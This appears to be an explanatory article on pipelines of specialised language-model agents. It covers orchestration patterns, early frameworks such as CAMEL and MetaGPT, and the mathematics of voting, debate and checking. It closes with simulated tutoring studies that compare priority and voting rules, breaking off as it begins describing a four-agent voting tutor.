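# Language-model pipelines with specialised agents: coordination, conflict resolution and traceable outputs

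## What a pipeline of specialised agents is

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to text. Most people know it as a single assistant, where one model receives a question and all its makers' instructions, then writes the whole answer. Some systems instead divide the work by calling a language model several times, giving each call different instructions, and joining the outputs into one result for the user. Developers use such systems to write software, draft contracts, handle support requests and teach.

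### Agents, handoffs and traces

An agent in a pipeline is a language model that the system calls with its own instructions, context and sometimes tools. Other parts of the system then use its output. The context is the text that goes into the model along with the request, such as earlier messages or a learner's past answers. Tools are functions like web search or a calculator. A role prompt limits the agent to one job and usually sits in the system message, which the model receives before any conversation starts. In *CAMEL*, an early framework of this sort, Li, Hammoud and colleagues included lines such as "Never flip roles!" and "Never instruct me!" in the role prompts because agents in their first trials had taken on each other's jobs.

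The agents need not be different models. In their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that CAMEL's two agents come from one model and differ mainly in their prompts. "Specialised" therefore often means only that an agent has narrower instructions and perhaps different information.

A pipeline connects agents so that the output of some becomes the input of others and the user receives one result. The orchestrator determines which agents run, in what order and with what information. It may be a few lines of ordinary code or another language model. A handoff passes work and context from one agent to the next, and the receiving agent gets no other information about earlier steps. The trace is the stored record of which agent acted at each step of a run, what it received and what it produced.

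The terms "agent" and "handoff" have both narrow and wide meanings. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process, and calls a system a "workflow" if code fixes the path. Many pipelines of specialised agents are workflows by that definition. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* applies "handoff" only to a full transfer of control, as when a support agent gives a customer's case to a billing specialist. In its wider sense, "handoff" also covers sending a draft out for checking and getting it back.

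Qi and colleagues write a multi-agent system as S = (A, E, C, G, Π). A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the rules for exchanging messages, G the graph of which agents can send messages to which, and Π the policies by which they work together. A single assistant has no other agents to exchange messages with, so C and G have nothing to regulate.

The difference between a single model and a pipeline matters most when instructions conflict. A single model prompted to be both accurate and encouraging balances the two as it writes, and the user sees only the result. In a pipeline, each agent can produce its own proposal, a candidate text for the system's output, and the system then needs a procedure for choosing among the proposals.

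### A wrong answer and a discouraged learner

Suppose a learner adds one half and one third, writes two fifths, and says that fractions are hopeless. Two agents receive the message. The tutor agent has instructions to correct errors as soon as they appear, so it proposes explaining that adding the numerators and denominators separately does not work, and asking for a common denominator. The motivational agent has instructions to protect the learner's confidence, so it proposes praising the attempt and leaving the error for later.

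Neither agent has malfunctioned, but only one agent's text can come first in the reply. If the pipeline simply joined the two texts, the learner could read that the work was good and, a line later, that it was wrong.

An arbitration rule is the procedure for choosing between the agents' proposals. It might give correctness a fixed priority, count votes, or leave the choice to a judge. Before the choice is made, the agents might read and criticise each other's proposals, which is called deliberation.

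The system could stagger its agents' contributions over time, for example by praising the learner now and correcting them after their next message. Staggering can turn a conflict over content into a decision about order, but the learner may practise the wrong method in the meantime.

If the reply calls the faulty method "good thinking", a teacher needs to find out whether the motivational agent wrote those words or a merging step applied praise for the learner's effort to the method. This requires traceability, which means that each part of the output can be traced to an agent and a step.

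The example is invented, but existing systems resemble it. *LLM Agents for Education* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-agent system in which one agent drafts feedback on a student's answer and the other revises the draft to curb overpraise and excessive inferences. The reviser always works last, so the order of the steps serves as the arbitration rule. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) describes a quiz-writing system that settles disagreements by rank. One agent writes questions, two others criticise the language and the construction of the items, and a supervisor agent gives final approval.

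### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a fixed sequence. Microsoft's example is a law firm's contract software, in which one agent selects a template, another adapts the clauses, a third checks them against regulations and a fourth assesses risk. The workflow, rather than the agents, sets the order. For the discouraged learner, the tutor agent might write the correction and the motivational agent might then reword it. The later agent produces the final wording, but it also receives any errors made earlier. Microsoft advises against using a fixed sequence when early stages may produce poor output and nothing stops later stages from building on it.

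When a central orchestrator directs workers, the steps can vary from case to case. Anthropic describes a central model that breaks a task into parts, delegates them to worker models and combines their results. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a small system of this kind that answers questions about supply chains. A Commander agent receives the user's question, gets code from a Writer agent and sends it to a Safeguard agent to check. If the Safeguard clears the code, the Commander runs it and sends the result to the Writer to interpret. Otherwise, the Commander sends the problem back to the Writer.

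A tutoring orchestrator could likewise request proposals from both agents and compose the reply, or call only one of them. A router always calls only one. Microsoft (2026) describes that design as sending each request to one specialist, without combining responses. This avoids open conflict, but a learner who needs both kinds of help gets only one. According to Qi and colleagues, a central orchestrator can also become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole system may fail too.

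Agents can also talk to each other as equals and decide among themselves who acts next. The motivational agent could read the tutor agent's correction, criticise its tone, and prompt a revision before the learner sees anything. Such conversations become hard to control as more agents join. Four agents that can all write to one another have twelve links, counting each direction separately, compared with three for four agents in a line. Microsoft suggests limiting group chats to three agents or fewer, partly to avoid endless loops. In practice, the agents are often not fully equal. In Microsoft's version of the group chat, for example, a manager determines which agents can respond next.

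In the remaining arrangement, agents work on the same input without seeing each other's output, and a final step merges the results. In Microsoft's example, a system sends a stock's ticker symbol to four agents, which analyse the company's finances, its price patterns, public sentiment and its environmental and social record. The system then combines their findings into a recommendation. With this arrangement, the tutor and motivational agents would both write complete replies, and the merging step would have to resolve the whole conflict between them. Microsoft tells developers to avoid the pattern if they have no clear strategy for handling contradictory results.

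These arrangements overlap because they concern different design choices. Qi and colleagues separate the pattern of control, which may be central, distributed or a mixture, from the flow of information, which may be sequential or parallel. An orchestrator can run its workers one after another or all at once, and a fixed sequence can include a stage in which two agents argue. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a software library, includes ready-made sequential, concurrent, group-chat, manager-led and handoff patterns.

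### History: scripted characters and the frameworks of 2023

Tutoring software had characters with separate roles long before language models could play them. In Betty's Brain, a science program from Vanderbilt University, pupils taught a character called Betty while another, Mr. Davis, acted as mentor. Li and Zheng describe older teaching agents in general as reliant on rules and limited dialogue models, which restricted how naturally they could respond. Designers of such systems could script which character would speak. When a model writes each line afresh, nobody knows beforehand what the agents will propose, so the system has to coordinate them while it runs.

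Four frameworks from 2023 shaped much of the later work. CAMEL showed that two agents could carry a task forward with little human steering. A person supplied an idea and two roles, such as a trading program to be built by a stock trader and a Python programmer. Another agent turned the idea into a specific task. The "AI user" then gave one instruction at a time, and the "AI assistant" carried it out, until the AI user declared the task complete. Li and colleagues recorded failures in which roles flipped, the assistant repeated its instructions, or messages looped without end. They also added an early form of arbitration, an optional critic, either a model or a person, that could select among proposals.

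*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) chains pairs of this kind to design, code and test software, in that order. Two agents discuss each subtask until they reach consensus, and only the agreed solution passes to the next phase. This limits how much text later agents have to read, but it also means they don't see objections that were rejected. To prevent guessing, the assistant is told to ask for missing details, such as the exact name of a software component, before it answers.

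*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaces chat between agents with documents. Five agents play a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality tester, and follow the written procedures of a software company. Each agent produces a document in a set format and publishes it to a shared pool. The others subscribe to the documents their roles require, and an agent starts work only when all the documents it depends on have arrived. Hong and colleagues report that MetaGPT outperformed ChatDev, while Qian and colleagues report the reverse. Each team used software tasks it had assembled itself, so the comparisons do not settle which design is better.

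AutoGen turned the idea into a general library. An agent could be a language model, a tool, a person or a combination of these, and developers could program the agents' conversations in code or in plain language. Its group-chat manager repeatedly picked the next speaker, collected the response and broadcast it to all the agents. This let a model decide the order of speakers during the run.

Code can be tested, which gave the three software-building systems an advantage over the tutoring case. MetaGPT's engineer agent, for example, runs its code against tests and retries up to three times if they fail. No comparable test can show whether a discouraged learner should hear praise or a correction first.

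### Why builders split a task

Builders most often justify specialised agents by saying that each can focus on its own part of the task. According to Anthropic's guide, models generally do better on tasks with several considerations when a separate call handles each one. Li and Zheng report a similar argument in education, that dividing teaching functions among agents lets each specialise. If this is right, a tutor agent that doesn't have to encourage students should explain fractions better than a single model that does both.

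A related claim is that an agent that did not write a text should be better at finding its faults. Wu and colleagues tested a version of this claim on 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. They compared a single agent that both wrote the code and checked its safety with separate agents for the two jobs. Using separate agents raised the F1 score for spotting unsafe code (which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms) by 35% with GPT-3.5 and by 8% with GPT-4. Because the gain was much smaller with the stronger model, and both models are now several generations old, the result is weak evidence of how much today's models would gain.

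Modularity is an engineering reason to use specialised agents. Microsoft says developers can add or change an agent without redesigning the system, and Wu and colleagues say developers can build, test and maintain each agent separately. This is true only to the extent that the agents are independent. For example, a motivational agent tuned to soften a tutor agent's blunt corrections may soften them too much if developers replace the tutor with a gentler one. Running agents that do not need each other's output at the same time can shorten waits, but merging their outputs also takes time.

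Specialised agents can also make disagreement visible when they exchange written messages, which people can inspect. Microsoft says the shared thread of a group chat makes the process auditable. In the tutoring system, a teacher could see that the motivational agent had proposed delaying the correction and that the system overruled it. A single model might weigh the same considerations without leaving separate proposals to examine. This benefit depends on the system keeping the messages and on the final text still matching them after any merging or rewriting.

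Each additional agent also requires at least one more model call, and Qi and colleagues warn that more diverse roles make a system more sensitive to mismatched handoffs and cascading errors. A fair test of any claimed benefit therefore compares the pipeline with a single model given the same information and a carefully written prompt. Anthropic recommends starting with the simplest solution, often a single well-prepared call, and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome.

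## What proofs and models say about voting, debate and checking

Mathematical models show when voting, debate and checking should each beat a single agent, but the results hold only for agents that behave as the model assumes. They mostly apply to questions with one right answer, such as the sum of one half and one third, rather than choices such as whether to offer correction or praise.

### Voting among independent agents

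Several recent papers build on the model in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). In the model, a question has K possible answers, one of which is correct. Each agent's belief is a list of K positive numbers, one for each answer. With two possible answers, the belief (3,2) puts three units of weight on the correct answer and two on the wrong one.

To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities centred on given weights, and then uses them to draw one answer. Over both draws, the chance of each answer equals its share of the weight, so an agent with belief (3,2) is right 60% of the time. The two random steps imitate a language model, which can give different answers when asked the same question again.

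Suppose five such agents answer independently and the more common answer wins. The majority is right if three, four or five agents are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 21 such agents, this rises to about 83%. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

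Choi and colleagues prove a version for any number of possible answers, K. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of its closest rival. If the number of agents N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²). This bound approaches 1 as N grows, even if each agent is usually wrong, as long as the right answer is more likely than any other single answer. But with four possible answers and a gap of 0.2, the theorem applies only to groups of more than 100 agents.

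A second bound, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), covers groups of any size whose agents are right with probability p above one half. For five agents at 60%, it gives a lower bound of about 10%, far below the exact probability of 68%. For pipelines of three to seven agents, calculating the probability directly is more useful than using either bound.

Voting amplifies error in the same way. If each of the five agents is right only 40% of the time on a two-answer question, the majority is right 32% of the time. An average accuracy of 60% therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will help. If the agents are always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves accuracy at 60%.

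### Why debate can leave the expected belief unchanged

Papers on this subject usually call deliberation "debate". In Choi and colleagues' model, agents revise their answers by counting, adding one unit of weight to an option each time they read an answer that favours it.

The agent with belief (3,2) now reads five answers from agents whose mean belief in the right answer is also 0.6. If three are right, its belief becomes (6,4), which is still 0.6. Four right answers would raise it to 0.7, and two would lower it to 0.5. The belief rises about a third of the time and falls about a third of the time, but its expected value stays at (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6 because the agent reads 5 × 0.6 = 3 right answers on average.

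Mathematicians call a sequence like this, whose expected next value always equals the current one, a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief is a martingale whenever it equals the average belief of the agents whose answers that agent reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another's answers meet this condition. Agents arranged in a line or a ring may not, because they read different answers and their beliefs diverge.

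Specialised agents may also break the condition, since some may know more than others. If the agent at 0.6 reads five answers from peers with a mean belief of 0.8, its expected belief rises to 0.7. If the peers' mean is 0.4, it falls to 0.5. Debate pulls each agent towards the group's average, which helps the weaker agents and harms the stronger ones. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if every agent reads every other agent's answers and all their beliefs carry the same total weight.

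The theorem is about each agent's belief, not the accuracy of the final vote. After one round in the example, all five agents have read the same five answers and hold the same new belief, so a lucky or unlucky first round helps or misleads them all. Averaged over the possible first rounds, a vote after the debate is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less than the 68.3% from voting immediately.

### The test on seven benchmarks

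Choi and colleagues tested the prediction with groups of five agents, all running on the same small 2024 model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school word problems, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies. A single Qwen agent averaged 72%, compared with 77% for voting and 74% for the best form of debate. For Llama, the averages were 62%, 72% and 70%.

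The results behind these averages vary considerably by benchmark. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 76% with two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others, compared with 99% with voting. On common sense, it scored 86% with debate and 83% with voting. Without arithmetic, the two methods would be level on average for Qwen, but voting would still lead by about two and a half points for Llama.

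Individual accuracy was also less steady than the theorem predicts. Over five rounds, the Qwen agents' average accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic but changed by only about one percentage point on common sense.

Even how the answers were extracted affected the result. With an extraction program from an earlier study, debate beat voting on the word problems by 75% to 67%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%.

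A few smaller tests used stronger or more specialised agents. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, voting and debate never differed by more than two points. When Qwen agents were given the roles of doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer, debate scored 84% on medical questions and voting scored 82%. A similar mix of roles did worse with debate than with voting on school mathematics. All these models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents would gain from debate.

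In another experiment, the researchers used an answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. No working system has an answer key, but the experiment shows how much debate could gain if agents kept right answers and changed only wrong ones. A realistic substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, raised Qwen's average to 76%, still just below the result from voting.

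### Conditions under which debate helps

Later researchers accept the martingale proof but change its assumptions. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, drop the assumption that every answer counts equally, whatever reasoning supports it. In their model, each response reflects an underlying reading of the task, and the other agents treat the response as evidence about which reading is correct. If the task is to add fractions, for example, one agent's worked solution with a common denominator could persuade agents that had added numerators and denominators separately, whereas a vote would discard it.

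Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more likely to be right than the initial vote, provided that at least one first-round response fits the correct reading better than any other reading. The proof also assumes that responses are independent once the reading is fixed. The researchers acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases can violate this assumption.

Their experiments used seven agents and up to ten rounds. Across 22 pairings of a model with a benchmark, debate scored higher than voting in 15, lower in six and the same in one. Many of the differences were smaller than the standard errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests models as judges, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench. On another benchmark, most groups were either all right or all wrong within two rounds, so debate had ended disagreement even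 in groups that were wrong.

Answers can also be weighted by confidence instead of counted equally. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, and trained them to report confidence accurately and to use other agents' scores. If more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. In the earlier example, if right answers have a weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8, the agent's expected belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.64. If the agents are most confident when wrong, so that the weights are reversed, it falls to about 0.56.

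Zhu and colleagues also changed the starting answers, by sampling ten and choosing the five that differed most from each other. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The method drops the assumption that the starting answers are an ordinary random sample, but keeps the martingale. The proof that it helps assumes that debate succeeds at least as often when it starts with more distinct answers. That may not hold, because selecting for variety discards repeated answers, which are often right.

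With both changes, the two small models beat voting in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7 points. Some of the gain may come from the extra training. Agents that started from varied answers and learned to pick the best one, without any reward for accurate confidence, beat voting in eight of the 16.

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that agents only count the answers they read. Their agents also make a "private critique" of those answers, which adds further weight. Suppose the agent with belief (3,2) reads five answers as before, and its critique adds two units of weight, 1.6 of them to the right answer. Its expected belief becomes (3 + 3 + 1.6)/12, or about 0.63. If the critique split its two units in the same proportion as the existing belief, the expectation would stay at 0.60.

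The gains shrink with each round, because the same critique has less effect on a belief that already carries more weight. To improve the critiques, Liu and colleagues trained models on pairs of the models' own attempts at mathematics problems. With ordinary training, groups of five Qwen3-8B agents averaged 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after a round of debate. With debate training, the averages were 56.7% and 61.6%. The training relies on answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, and a dispute over whether to encourage or correct a learner has no such answer.

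In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all agents exchange answers on equal terms. A leader agent answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities behind its answer suggest it is unsure. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of 500 mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven and 74.8% for a three-agent debate. It used about a fifth as much text as the vote and a tenth as much as the debate.

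An uneven arrangement, in which a leader consults other agents, does not guarantee better answers. Yoa and colleagues' proof of improvement assumes that the consulted agents often give a useful hint, that the hint makes the leader more accurate, and that consulting them does no harm when they don't give one. If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, gets a correct hint on half of those, and is 20 percentage points more accurate with the hint, overall accuracy rises by three points.

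### What correlated errors do to voting

Agents with the same training data, model or prompt are likely to make the same mistakes. If five agents always give the same answer, a majority vote is only as accurate as one agent. Suppose instead that they share one answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest. If each agent is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time. That gain of about 4 percentage points is roughly half what full independence would bring.

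Liu and colleagues express the loss from correlated answers as an effective number of voters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the strength of the correlation. In their bound on voting error, five agents with ρ at 0.25 count as 2.5 independent ones, and a hundred count as fewer than four. Debate can increase ρ because agents that read the same messages tend to converge. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy often peaks after a few rounds and then declines.

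Models from different companies also share errors. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, each prompted to use a different reasoning style, in debates on 1,754 questions. The final answers split two to one on 39.1% of questions, and the model in the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. Majority voting answered 74.3% of all questions correctly. A perfect rule for when to side with the minority would have raised that to 84.3%.

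The 25.5% figure alone does not prove that the errors were correlated, because three independent agents, each right 74.5% of the time on two-answer questions, would produce it too. But a vote among those agents would be right about 84% of the time, nearly ten points more than He and colleagues observed. This gap suggests that the models often failed together, perhaps because some questions were hard for all of them.

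An LLM judge that read the debates and could overrule the majority changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. A small statistical classifier did better, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct. Its inputs included which agents had changed position, whether the minority had introduced new arguments, and quality scores from GPT-4o.

### When a checking agent lowers quality

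The judge's failure is an example of a more general problem with checking. A short model, derived here rather than drawn from a published study, shows when it arises. Let c be the share of an agent's work that is correct before checking. The checker repairs a share r of the wrong items and harms a share h of the right ones. After checking, the correct share is

c(1 − h) + (1 − c)r

Checking helps if the repairs, (1 − c)r, outnumber the harms, ch. The two are equal when c = r/(r + h), and checking lowers quality when c is higher than that.

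If the checker repairs 10% of wrong items and spoils 2% of right ones, checking improves the results only when less than about 83% (0.10/0.12) of the items start out correct. If 60% start out correct, checking raises the share to 62.8%. If 95% start out correct, checking lowers it to 93.6%, because so few items are wrong that the checker spoils more than it repairs.

Repeating the check does not solve this. If r and h stay the same, every pass moves the correct share closer to 83%, from above or below. A checker that repaired half the errors and still harmed only 2% of correct items would have a break-even point of 96%. An upgrade that raises the first agent's accuracy above the break-even point turns a useful checker into a harmful one, so developers need to measure r and h again after each change.

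The formula treats every item alike, but the errors a good agent still makes may be the hardest to find, so r may fall as c rises. r may also be low if the checker runs on the same model as the writer and misses the same errors. Some mistakes may also do more damage than others. If telling a learner that a right answer is wrong does three times as much damage as a repair does good, the break-even point becomes r/(r + 3h), which is 62.5% with the original rates. Benchmark experiments can measure the rates of repair and harm directly, but how much weight to give each is a matter of judgement.

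### Conflicts with no right answer

In all these results, success means reaching the correct answer. The tutor and motivational agents from the earlier example can agree that two fifths is wrong and still disagree about what to tell the learner first. Someone must decide what counts as a good reply before there is a chance of being "right", such as 60%, to put into the formula.

If the best reply were defined as the one after which learners score highest a week later, the question of which reply is best would have an answer, at least on average, and voting could help if the agents predicted scores well enough. But a reply that improves next week's score might also make the learner more likely to give up mathematics. A vote among agents can't settle how much each outcome matters, so the teacher or the system's builders have to decide.

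Without a shared measure of success, a vote only combines preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can do all of the following: accept any set of rankings and always return a consistent group ranking; place one option above another whenever every agent does; compare any two options using only the agents' rankings of those two; and prevent any single agent from determining every comparison.

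For example, suppose a third agent, which plans the dialogue, joins the other two. The options are to correct the learner now, give a hint, or praise the attempt and postpone the correction.

- The tutor agent ranks correction first, then the hint, then praise.
- The dialogue agent ranks the hint first, then praise, then correction.
- The motivational agent ranks praise first, then correction, then the hint, because a hint could lead to another failed attempt.

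Two of the three agents prefer correction to a hint, two prefer a hint to praise, and two prefer praise to correction. Whichever option the system chooses, a majority prefers another. If the orchestrator compares correction with the hint first and then compares the winner with praise, praise wins. If it compares the hint with praise first, correction wins, so the order of the comparisons determines the outcome.

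Designers can avoid the problem by giving up one of Arrow's requirements. Always giving the tutor agent priority makes it a "dictator" in Arrow's sense. Software agents, unlike citizens, have no right to an equal say, so the usual objection to a dictator doesn't apply. The rule is also easy to predict and trace. Researchers have tried both priorities and votes in simulated tutoring systems.

Designers can also limit the ways agents disagree. Majority votes between pairs of options do not form a cycle if the number of agents is odd, the options lie along a line (such as how many messages to wait before correcting), and each agent likes an option less the further it is from its favourite. Scores give the system more information than rankings, but only if a seven from the motivational agent means the same as a seven from the tutor agent.

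### Consistent agents and an inconsistent reply

A different problem arises when agents vote on the parts of a reply. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in 2002. Suppose three agents accept the rule that the system should correct the learner now if and only if the mistake shows a misunderstanding and the learner is ready to hear about it. One agent, which specialises in diagnosing errors, judges the mistake to be a slip.

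| | Is it a misunderstanding? | Is the learner ready? | Correct now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motivational agent | Yes | No | No |
| Diagnostic agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's judgements are consistent with the rule, but the majority's are not. A system that assembled its reply from the judgements that won a majority could tell the learner that the method rests on a misunderstanding and that now is a good time to look at it, but that they will leave it for another day.

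List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond simple majority voting. When judgements are logically connected in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgements as input, treat all agents alike and all propositions alike, and always return a complete and consistent set for the group.

The system would correct the learner now if the agents voted only on the two reasons and it derived the decision from those votes, but it would wait if they voted only on the decision. Both procedures are defensible, yet they give opposite replies from the same judgements. The system could instead have each agent write a complete reply and then choose one, which would be at least as consistent as the agent that wrote it.

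The example also shows that tracing a reply to its sources may not reveal why it went wrong. A teacher who traced each part of the contradictory reply would find that each of the three agents had reasoned consistently. The fault lies in the arbitration rule, so the trace needs to record the rule and the votes as well as the agents' messages.

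## Simulated lessons: settling conflicts by priority or by vote

Two studies tested arbitration rules on whole tutoring replies, which have no answer key. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) put a tutor's specialists in a fixed order of priority. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) had four agents vote on each reply.

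Both studies used simulated learners. Unlike a classroom, a simulation can repeat a lesson hundreds of times and change only the rule for settling conflicts, but any learning it shows follows from the assumptions built into the simulated learner. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that an LLM judge's score, a simulated student's next answer and a later test of real students are not interchangeable as evidence. Of the 88 tutoring studies they coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task.

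### A tutor with a fixed order of priority

Kadir's tutor, ES-LLMs (Ensemble of Specialized LLMs), teaches school mathematics one problem at a time. Each turn starts with an estimate of what the learner knows, made with Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s that stores, for each skill, the probability p that the learner has mastered it. Each skill also has three other probabilities: the chance s that a learner who has mastered it slips, the chance g that one who has not guesses correctly, and the chance t of learning it at each attempt.

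A right answer changes p to p(1 − s)/(p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g), and a wrong answer changes it to ps/(ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)). To allow for learning, the method then adds t times the difference between 1 and the new estimate. Suppose the learner who wrote two fifths started at p = 0.4, with s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1. The wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.08, and the learning adjustment raises it to 0.17. Three right answers in a row would raise it to 0.97, above the threshold of 0.95 at which the tutor moves on to a new problem.

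Six components use this estimate and the record of attempts:

- EthicsBot enforces limits, for example by refusing a hint to a learner who has not yet tried the problem.
- AssessmentBot updates the estimate of mastery.
- FeedbackBot confirms an answer, nudges the learner or calls for a correction.
- ScaffoldBot offers a minimal, medium or full hint, up to a maximum number of hints.
- MotivatorBot proposes encouragement after low confidence or a run of errors.
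- TutorBot proposes the next problem once the learner has mastered the skill.

When proposals conflict, the orchestrator applies a fixed order of priority: safety, assessment, feedback, scaffolding, motivation. Kadir borrowed the idea from a robotics design in which higher layers of control suppress lower ones. If ScaffoldBot proposes a full hint before the learner has made an attempt, EthicsBot's refusal cancels the hint.

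The system calls a language model only after it has applied its rules to reach decisions. It sends GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the decisions and a short summary of the learner's state, with instructions to phrase the decisions as one reply without changing them. If the model is unavailable, the system uses fixed templates for the wording.

The paper gives two accounts of what reaches the model. In one, the orchestrator selects a single active agent and mutes the rest. In the other, it passes on an ordered list of decisions for the model to combine. The discouraged learner would get a correction and no encouragement under the first account, but a correction, a hint and some encouragement under the second. A sample lesson that mixes encouragement with hints fits the ordered list better.

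On either account, ES-LLMs has only one agent, the language model that words the reply. The six "bots" are rules in ordinary code, and Kadir explains that "ensemble" refers to these rules working in parallel. The study therefore tests a priority order and the separation of decisions from wording, not whether several language models teach better than one.

### What 2,400 simulated lessons measured

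Kadir defined four types of learner, from struggling to high-achieving, using data from 1,709 students on the online mathematics platform ASSISTments. Kadir then simulated each type 600 times, randomly varying its knowledge-tracing numbers. The comparison tutor was a single call to GPT-4o mini, which both decided what to do and worded the reply.

ES-LLMs followed teaching rules, such as requiring an attempt before a hint, 100% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the single-call tutor. ES-LLMs averaged 0.44 hints per lesson, and the single-call tutor averaged 6.8. (The paper reports this as twelve times as many, but the averages give a ratio of about fifteen.) However, estimated mastery rose less with ES-LLMs (0.40) than with the single-call tutor (0.70).

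The score for following the rules was perfect because the code blocks hints before an attempt, so a lower score would have pointed to a bug. A separate check of whether the wording model ever gave away an answer that the rules had withheld would be more informative, but Kadir reports none.

The comparison tutor's 62.4% is hard to interpret because the paper does not report whether the tutor's prompt included the rules. The tutor received the same problem and dialogue history as ES-LLMs, and Kadir acknowledges that a stronger baseline might change the results. A fairer experiment would add a single-call tutor with the rules in its prompt, and another with a simple program that blocks early hints. If the program alone prevented the violations, the specialists and their priority order would have added nothing on this measure.

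Kadir calls the difference in learning a "Mastery Gain Paradox", in which too much help inflates short-term performance while real mastery stagnates. This is plausible because if a learner copies an answer from a full hint and the system counts it as right, the estimate of mastery rises even though the learner may have learned nothing. Adak and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in a tutor trained on simulated students. Rewarding immediate success made the tutor reveal more solutions, while stricter teaching lowered the short-term completion rate.

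However, the simulation includes no later problem without hints, so it cannot separate inflated estimates from real learning. The priority tutor did worse on the only reported measure of learning, and its results varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.42 compared with 0.19. Since no gain can exceed 1, a standard deviation of 0.42 around an average of 0.40 means some simulated learners gained 0.1 or less.

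The paper puts more weight on the gain per hint, which was 0.33 for ES-LLMs and 0.10 for the other tutor. Dividing ES-LLMs' average gain by its average number of hints gives 0.91, so the 0.33 must have been averaged in another way, which the paper does not explain. Gain per hint also favours a tutor that gives few hints, even if its learners needed more.

The simulation also cannot measure any harm from putting motivation last. Knowledge tracing has parameters for slipping, guessing and learning but none for discouragement, so these learners cannot give up on fractions after a blunt correction. The learner model therefore doesn't represent the conflict between the tutor agent and the motivational agent.

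ES-LLMs used 590 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per turn instead of 1,300, and replied in 625 milliseconds instead of 800. The token saving came largely from sending the model a short summary rather than the full conversation, which a tutor without specialists could also do.

### What the expert raters preferred

Six educators and education researchers also compared 24 pairs of lessons without knowing which tutor had produced each lesson. The pairs covered eight patterns of learner behaviour, such as asking for hints without trying, at three levels of difficulty. The experts preferred ES-LLMs in 132 of the 144 comparisons and the single-call tutor in ten, with two ties. Six language models used as judges chose ES-LLMs in 114.

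The ratings are the study's best evidence that the replies were good, because experienced people made them. On a five-point scale, the experts gave ES-LLMs 4.67 for scaffolding and guidance and the other tutor 2.68. The gap was smallest for tone and style, where the scores were 4.76 and 4.15. But the 144 opinions are not independent, because they cover only 24 pairs, each judged six times. An expert's approval also does not show that a learner would learn more.

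The experts praised ES-LLMs partly for behaviour that the rules had guaranteed, such as withholding answers from learners who kept typing "idk". ES-LLMs is "Dialogue A" in every comment Kadir quotes, and if it always came first, its position may have helped it a little. The experts who preferred the single-call tutor did so mainly on trivial sums such as 3 + 0, where the specialists offered unnecessary support.

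### Four agents and four ways to vote

In Qiu and Gill's system, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generates every proposal. The scaffolding agent breaks the task into steps and gives hints. The misconception agent names and explains the error. The motivation agent protects the learner's confidence, and the metacognitive agent asks learners to reflect on their own thinking.

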